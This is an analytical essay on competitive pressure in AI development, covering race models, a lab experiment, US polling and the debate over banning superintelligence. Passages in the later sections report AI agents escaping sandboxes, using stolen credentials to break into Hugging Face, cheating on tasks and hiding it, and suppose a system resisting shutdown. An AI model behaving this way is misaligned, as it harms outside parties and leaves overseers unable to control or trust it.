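Start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$, because the AI has to work and the team then gains $e$ from having built it. On the other side, the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. Cutting safety stops paying when $se/\mu = 1/n$, which gives

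$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Enmity reduces safety because losing hurts more. Extra teams reduce it because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't.

Information makes the race more dangerous still. With $\mu = 2$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
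|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. In a model of the race where every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the safety level it can maintain is only its lead over the runner-up divided by $e$, the enmity between teams. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, it takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. By Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are close enough together to fit this dangerous case, where the lead is small.

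If enmity is low and skill matters little, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams can also make a race safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and the strongest of many teams is seldom weak. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

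In most of the more recent models, crowded races are worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms above which companies race towards AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two racing laboratories take 28 months to cross it, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three take 18 months, with a 75% chance, and four or five take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. If the three had to follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

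Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model until three laboratories raced at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The model's more useful result is the size of the gap between what the companies do when they compete and what they would choose together, even though the calculation leaves out harm to the public.

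### Where the 2013 model fits badly

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed in their model that the race has a single winner. Today several companies sell similar AI systems at the same time, and the one in second place this spring may lead by autumn. Coming second therefore hurts a company less than their model implies, which should leave more room for precautions. But recursive self-improvement could give one company a permanent lead, which would make the assumption much more accurate.

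In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real company can cause an accident without winning. In September, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped from its training sandbox. If every company adds some danger of its own, extra companies increase the risk more than the model suggests. The model also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another and assigns their capabilities at random, whereas Elon Musk and Altman have a personal feud, and a company that is behind can buy more chips.

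The assumption that matters most for policy is that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. Under this assumption, information about rivals is dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close can only take fewer precautions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, and it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that information helps companies that can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Frontier companies can adjust their speed, so the newer model probably describes them better.

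The kind of information they share also matters. A public warning about a dangerous capability reveals to competitors that somebody has achieved it. In Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), such a warning sometimes prompts a rival to bring forward its next research investment, so the most advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often. Reporting the danger through a confidential channel can reduce this effect. Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every laboratory publishes its research findings immediately. In that case nobody can get ahead, so the laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real companies publish late and keep their best methods private, and anything they did publish would also reach foreign competitors.

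### An experiment with a small race

Models rely on assumptions about how people respond to incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these assumptions in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies.

Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more, earning 2.4 units to Safe's 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

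Only a player who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The incentive to play safely differed greatly between the groups. Over a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Yet players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the first group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. A separate test of the players' appetite for risk also did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

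The two researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to match their opponent. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Players who began with an Unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that ignored previous moves, players who were ahead were no more careful than those behind. Even the matching effect was only borderline significant in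 the regression the researchers had planned in advance.

The researchers acknowledge that the exploratory results do not prove that one move caused the next. A more basic limit is that every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. That would require a comparison group developing the same technology alone. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI disaster could hurt competitors and the public. And strangers playing for a few pounds are a poor substitute for a board of directors. Still, players tended to match their opponents, as one would expect in a stag hunt, which suggests that an early careless move can be hard to undo.

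Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game in groups of two to five. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, because each model responded differently. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, so these results are weak evidence of how companies behave.

### Can competition reward safety?

In the two-company example, a racer beats a slow rival 80% of the time, a figure that rests partly on an assumption about customers. If enough buyers distrusted a company that rushed, racing might win less often. If the figure fell below about 54%, going slowly would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

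Customers do pay for some kinds of safety, such as the reliability that Microsoft's business customers want. They find out within weeks whether a model makes mistakes in their accounts, but they can't judge precautions against a rare catastrophe until those precautions fail. They also can't judge a model that is still in training, because it has no customers yet.

The law could supply the loss $L$ by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This should work for accidents that a company can afford. It works less well for the worst accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers might not be able to cover the rest. Gan's model gives another reason not to rely on liability alone. If each of three laboratories fully counts the danger its own research adds, but still competes for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from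 75% to 33%. If instead being first no longer helps to win the prize, the chance falls to 12%, even though each laboratory still counts only a third of the danger it adds.

Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety work because each fears losing to a less careful rival, is "very real". But he believes a "race to the top" can counteract it, mostly through reputation, as companies copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers and good publicity.

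Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because researchers are scarce, as Meta's offers in 2025 showed, and attracting them with a published safety policy costs less than attracting them with higher pay.

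The computer scientist David Bau, in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), takes the strategy to mean building the most powerful AI first, so that a careful laboratory can set the norms for everyone else. Amodei denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says it works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead, but concedes that it works better for one that is, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the two-company example, Anthropic would be trying to change the payoffs while still moving at the top speed they reward.

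Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread between companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's. These policies state which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The commentary *Two Anthropics* points out that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure might have arrived at similar policies anyway. It adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for revenue and contracts.

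A case from September 2026 has clearer dates. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Later that month, it and its rivals signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that called for similar steps. The companies moved in the direction Amodei predicted, but a government brought them together, so the case does not show that the market would have done so. His account of recruitment would be more convincing if he named the practices and the rivals, because outsiders now have only his word for it.

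The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, graded seven companies in the summer of 2025 on their preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and the other five companies an F (results reproduced in Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). One set of grades, now more than a year old, cannot show whether standards were rising or falling. It does show that four years after its founding, Anthropic had neither reached a standard that a critical outsider considered adequate nor brought any competitor up to one by its example.

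Companies could also copy each other's safety practices without slowing down. Publishing a policy or admitting an evaluator hurts a company much less than arriving three months late, and either can help it recruit. Gan estimates that if three laboratories each raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the laboratories would also respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising the share of computing power they use to make models more capable from 50% to 75%.

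## What does the public want?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The sample came from a panel that NORC recruits at random, and the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Random recruitment makes the result more reliable than those of many online polls, which rely on volunteers.

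In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 47% of a national sample of adults said American AI companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The other 23% chose one of two other answers or gave none. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported from its own poll that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

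Many of these people worry about more than their jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone whose main fear is misuse might be satisfied with tight controls on who can use a model, even if companies kept building at the same speed.

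### Slowing down, regulating, proving safety and never building

Headlines often merge four positions. People may want AI to develop more slowly, the government to regulate it, companies to build superintelligence only after proving it safe, or nobody to build superintelligence at all. A person can hold one of these views without the others. For example, a voter might want strict safety tests but be happy for a model that passed them to go on sale the next day.

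Regulation has the broadest support. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. This is stronger evidence of support because the question mentioned a drawback. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, asked 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In that survey, 68% said too little and only 8% said too much.

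Large majorities also want proof of safety first, at least when pollsters ask about it separately. In October 2025, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", and 76% said yes while 12% said no. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

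Demand Progress asked about releasing AI, while the AI Policy Institute asked about building it. Most respondents were probably not thinking about this difference.

Pollsters have asked less often whether people oppose building superintelligence outright. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026 and defined superintelligence for them as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. But someone who opposes companies building superintelligence now might accept a government building it, or a company building it in 20 years.

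The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer to asking whether superintelligence should never be built. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 45% of the slightly more than 2,000 adults it surveyed wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. Opinion is less hostile to AI in general. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that 46% of Americans disagreed with the statement that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it, given the potential benefits. Permanent opposition to superintelligence therefore seems to be the view of a large minority, although a single question from one firm is limited evidence.

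### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute had the same voters choose between policies in several pairs. The three policies were mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and no regulation.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
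| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. A newspaper could accurately report that voters prefer a ban by more than three to one or that they reject it by about the same margin, depending on which question it cited.

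The 21% is also hard to reconcile with the 82% who agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, since both questions describe a halt until somebody shows that the technology is safe. Some of the difference comes from the threshold, because a ban on anything more powerful than today's models would take effect at once, while smarter-than-human AI may sound a long way off. The format probably matters too, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. The question that got 21% did offer one, a set of standards that promised to prevent the worst outcomes without a halt.

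The available answers may also explain why 58% of Blue Rose's respondents said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, while only 30% in the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate their systems' safety. Quinnipiac's respondents could say that companies should slow down instead, an option Blue Rose's button question didn't offer.

Poll sponsors can influence results through the options they write. The AI Policy Institute, Demand Progress and the Future of Life Institute all favour tighter control of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the option of mandatory standards explicitly covered bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, which few people would choose. The institute also surveyed online volunteers. But Quinnipiac, a university with no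 campaign to promote, found even more support for mandatory standards, so biased wording cannot explain the whole majority. It may explain more of the support for particular policies, such as a ban, where results depend heavily on the alternative offered.

### Does China change people's minds?

President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, while the other 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

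The AP-NORC survey suggests that people care about competing with China, but less than they care about controlling AI. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, Fortune reports. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah, told reporters that she could not accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

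Republicans' concern about rivals is reflected in their support for keeping AI from them. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats backed export controls on AI. Only 55% of all voters supported coordinating with allies on standards.

None of this measures how many people would change their minds if they believed that slowing down meant losing to China. Fox's question assumed that careful development would reduce the risks, but did not say that it would put China ahead. A better test would ask half of a sample whether companies should slow down, and the other half whether they should slow down even if Chinese companies did not. The difference between the two results would show how much competition with China affects people's answers.

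### What has changed since 2025

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey from Bryson Gillette, the firm that later asked voters about companies building superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's survey of 2,000 adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, regulated development, and just under two-thirds wanted a pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe.

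A year later, 58% of the firm's respondents opposed companies building superintelligence. The lower figure does not show that opposition fell, because the later survey covered registered voters instead of all adults, and people who want a pause until AI is safe do not necessarily oppose building it. The two surveys show that the public was already cautious before the accidents, resignations and warnings of September 2026.

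Questions that a pollster repeats word for word are a better guide to change. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 percentage points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same period, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who expected more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened that year, after improving for two years.

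Opinion then seems to have settled. When Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life in September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, a change too small to mean much. That month's warnings about rogue AI agents had apparently not made people more pessimistic about their own lives, though they may have made them more worried about humanity's survival.

Comparisons between different pollsters are much less useful. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71% in a May poll by The Economist and YouGov and 64% in a September poll by AP-NORC. That difference could easily come from how the pollsters recruited people or which answers they offered, so it is weak evidence that public concern fell over the summer.

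### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but majorities of both want more caution. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, Labow reports. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

Democrats and Republicans are much closer on principles than on whether the government has done too little. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it. One reason may be that a question about the government's record invites people to judge Trump, a Republican president, whereas a question about what companies should do in future does not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found the parties far less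 divided over AI than over immigration, inflation or the economy.

Polls conflict on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of likely voters, 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Fox News also found that older voters were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. In the AP-NORC survey, however, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people aged 60 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over.

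AP-NORC and Annenberg probably represent young adults in general better, because both recruit at random and include people who do not vote. Gallup, too, found that enthusiasm fell most among the young in 2026. Age makes little difference to views on regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of people under 30 and 70% of those aged 65 and over said that the government had done too little.

Annenberg also compared people by how much they used AI. Heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, were evenly split on its effect on the country, with 29% expecting a positive effect and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used it that month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. It is unclear whether using AI makes people like it or people who dislike AI avoid it. The two groups differed much less on policy, as 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users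 said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Why people use a technology they want to slow down

More than a billion people use AI, and in the United States both use and worry have grown. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day. According to TechSpot, 27% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, however, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% in early spring to 21% in summer.

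Widespread use of chatbots is weak evidence that people want superintelligence or approve of the pace of AI development. People choose whether to use today's products, but they have no say in what a laboratory trains next. Anyone who gave up a chatbot would lose a useful tool without slowing OpenAI down.

People's expectations of AI also vary by area of life. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57% expected it to help medical research and 16% expected it to harm it. In the summer survey, 58% expected harm to jobs and 69% to privacy. Balara (2026) reports that voters in a Fox News poll that April were almost evenly divided about AI's effect on their own lives, with 30% saying it mostly hurt and 26% saying it mostly helped. On job creation, 56% said it was hurting and 21% said it was helping. Many people apparently find AI tolerable or useful themselves but still fear what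 it will do to the country.

People are especially reluctant to let AI make decisions. According to Rutgers, fewer than one in ten would allow it to make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. This reluctance matters for superintelligence because a system far more capable than people would be most useful where people let it decide.

Blue Rose asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success, in which humanity survives. Teslo reports that 65% of respondents opposed a world without work and 20% welcomed it, while 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", and that there may be a case for pausing until someone has a better plan.

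If Teslo is right, solving alignment would not be enough to win people over. But it is hard to know what respondents were imagining. A world without work could mean a comfortable income and free time, or poverty. Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, described the less attractive version, telling an interviewer that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. Mark Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" might well poll better than either version.

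All of these surveys are American. The United States has roughly 340 million people, so most of the world's billion or more AI users live elsewhere, and the surveys don't show whether those users want the race to slow down.

### How much does it matter to voters?

People who want AI to slow down may still care much more about the price of food. There is little direct evidence of where AI ranks among voters' concerns, and the best indirect evidence is a year old. In a CBS News poll of 17 to 19 December 2025, 73% of adults said the Trump administration was not focusing enough on lowering prices. Only 12% said the same about promoting AI, while 45% said the administration was focusing on that too much (CBS News, 2025). Because the question was about promoting AI, it did not measure how many people wanted the administration to focus more on restraining it.

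In the AI Policy Institute survey, 74% of voters thought AI would become more important in politics than it was in June. Neither party has gained much from the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Thirty-one percent approve of Trump's handling of AI.

Opposition has grown most over data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of adults who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in summer, while its measures of support for regulation and of pessimism about AI did not change significantly. A data centre is easier to object to than a training run because it has a known location and needs local permission. But support for banning new data centres locally depends on the alternative. In an AI Policy Institute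 poll, 57% of voters preferred a ban to a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to one that came with safety requirements and help for workers.

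## How have opponents framed their case, and how have the companies replied?

Opponents of superintelligence cannot object to a training run at a public hearing, so they have made much of their case in open letters.

The Future of Life Institute published the best-known open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No frontier company did so, although more than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible.

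Two months later, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed this one, which contained no specific request of them.

Mowshowitz argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the first letter, which called for a pause in 2023, weakened the second. He writes that people have for years used the first letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause. He welcomed the letter when it appeared but now thinks he was wrong to.

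### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025 and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when there was "strong public buy-in".

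Under these terms, superintelligence would stay illegal unless both experts considered it safe and the public strongly supported it. But the Statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition was met, or how much public support would count as strong.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the most prominent supporters. The signatories from politics included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The scientists included Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Prince Harry and Apple's co-founder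 Steve Wozniak also signed.

TechSpot counted more than 800 public figures who had signed the open letter in its first days. The total number of signatures later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The Statement's signatories did not all have the same worry. Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that AI companies wanted to "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". A ban on superintelligence would address neither of Gordon-Levitt's complaints, since chatbots that serve advertisements already exist. The breadth of the list is good evidence that opposition crosses party lines, but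 weaker evidence that the signatories would agree on a law.

When the Statement appeared, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have taken this number from a poll in which 5% supported unregulated development. The other 95% would include anyone who was unsure or would accept a race with rules.

Relations between the institute and OpenAI were already bad. TechSpot reported that a week earlier the institute had accused OpenAI of subpoenaing it and its president in retaliation for their calls for oversight. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it at the time, had been funding its critics.

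### What critics said about the ban

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, made the most detailed objection. He argued that a ban would have to be global, because otherwise someone outside it would build superintelligence as soon as they could. Enforcing a global ban would take an organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he considered worse than the problem. He also could not see how safety research would continue under the ban, since scientists can hardly agree that a technology is safe if nobody is allowed to develop it.

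Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

Supporters answered that people often agree on a goal before they agree on how to enforce it. Tegmark's example was child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. Others pointed out that governments already ban unsafe products without a world authority. That is true, but an unsafe superintelligence might endanger everyone, unlike an unsafe car, which mostly endangers drivers in the country that allows it.

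Ball's point about research is harder to answer. Scientists can learn a good deal about control from models weaker than people, and the ban would leave those legal. But nobody knows whether the lessons would apply to a much stronger system, so a cautious scientist might never agree that the first condition had been met. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he assumed the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

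Krishnan did not expect even AGI any time soon, and Mowshowitz also replied that, if so, a ban on superintelligence would not affect the industry for years. That reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that recent results in mathematics have convinced people inside the companies that superintelligence is close. A ban might therefore soon stop real projects.

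Ball is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In September 2026 he warned of "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. "A genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," he wrote in an essay quoted by Axios. He and the signatories seem to agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether a ban would help.

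### Losing control

Bengio made the argument about control to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. OpenAI had revealed one such case in July. A swarm of its agents escaped a closed test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

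Opponents argue that developers cannot yet guarantee what a model will pursue, and that a model more capable than the people watching it would be harder to catch and stop. They warn that although Hugging Face could recover from its attack, humanity might not recover from losing to a system that could out-plan it, so people need to solve the problem before anyone builds such a system.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, replies that machines have no inborn desire to preserve themselves, and therefore no reason to fight people for control. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need such a desire. They were after information that would help them complete a task. A far more capable system might resist being switched off simply because it could not finish its work afterwards.

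The opponents' argument is weakest when it moves from today's accidents to extinction. The attack shows that agents will break rules and laws to finish a job, but not how a superintelligence would behave. Even Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, considers the risk from current models low.

Mark Zuckerberg argued in September that laboratories have a strong natural incentive to get alignment right, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He thinks this commercial incentive and legal liability are the best safeguards, and that each company should look after the safety of its own models (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia has gone further, saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", a remark Quiroz-Gutierrez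 (2026) compares with Zuckerberg's position in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

Hugging Face was not the customer, so customers' dislike of agents that ignore them does little to protect it. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers to do what its user asked is serving that user well, and the market gives its maker little reason to object. Liability might give the maker a reason, if the stranger can find out what happened and sue. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that in October the two joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public.

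Altman and Amodei mostly accept the argument about control. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). But he also said that progress would stay rapid and that pacing did not mean stopping.

### What people would lose by waiting

If superintelligence would cure diseases, delaying it would cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, so that a year's delay costs 6 million lives. The world has a little over 8 billion people. The delay would save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than

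$$\frac{6\text{ million}}{8.3\text{ billion}} \approx 0.07\%,$$

or about one in 1,400. Somebody who thinks extinction has a 10% chance would need the year to remove less than a hundredth of that risk. Counting future generations would make the case for waiting stronger still.

Anyone who accepts a risk of several per cent has to argue that delay would not reduce it. That might be true. A year's delay could make things worse if only the careful companies stopped, and it would merely postpone the danger if nobody learned anything about alignment in that time. But someone who thinks the risk is one in a million should want superintelligence as soon as possible.

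Many opponents argue that people can have the benefits of AI without superintelligence. Moore wants companies to move quickly on AI for medicine and other practical uses, but not to build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Stephen Fry, another signatory, said that getting the most from AI does not require superintelligence. His claim is true only if specialised tools such as AlphaFold can deliver most of the benefits, and nobody knows what share of future cures would need a general system.

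Mustafa Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" is close to what these opponents want. His specialised medical systems would fall outside the Statement's definition, so Microsoft could build them during a ban. Zuckerberg's proposal to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" addresses a different complaint. It might spread the benefits, but it would create billions of systems without making any of them easier to control.

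### Who gave permission?

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that AI companies are putting people at risk without their consent. Torres asks readers to imagine a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would stop the company at once, but Torres says AI executives have made comparable statements about their own product and nobody has stopped them.

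The analogy shows why the objection goes beyond dislike of a product. Companies do not normally need a vote before they sell something, because people who dislike it need not buy it. But a person who has never used a chatbot would still die if AI destroyed humanity. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says more mildly that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity "if this is OK".

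Torres also accuses Altman of lying when he told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way to let people across much of the world vote for members of a new governing board. Altman explained that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held such elections, but that doesn't show whether Altman lied or the plan was later dropped.

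Torres overstates public opposition by predicting in the essay that voters would probably end the whole enterprise. In polls, more people want AI slowed or regulated than stopped.

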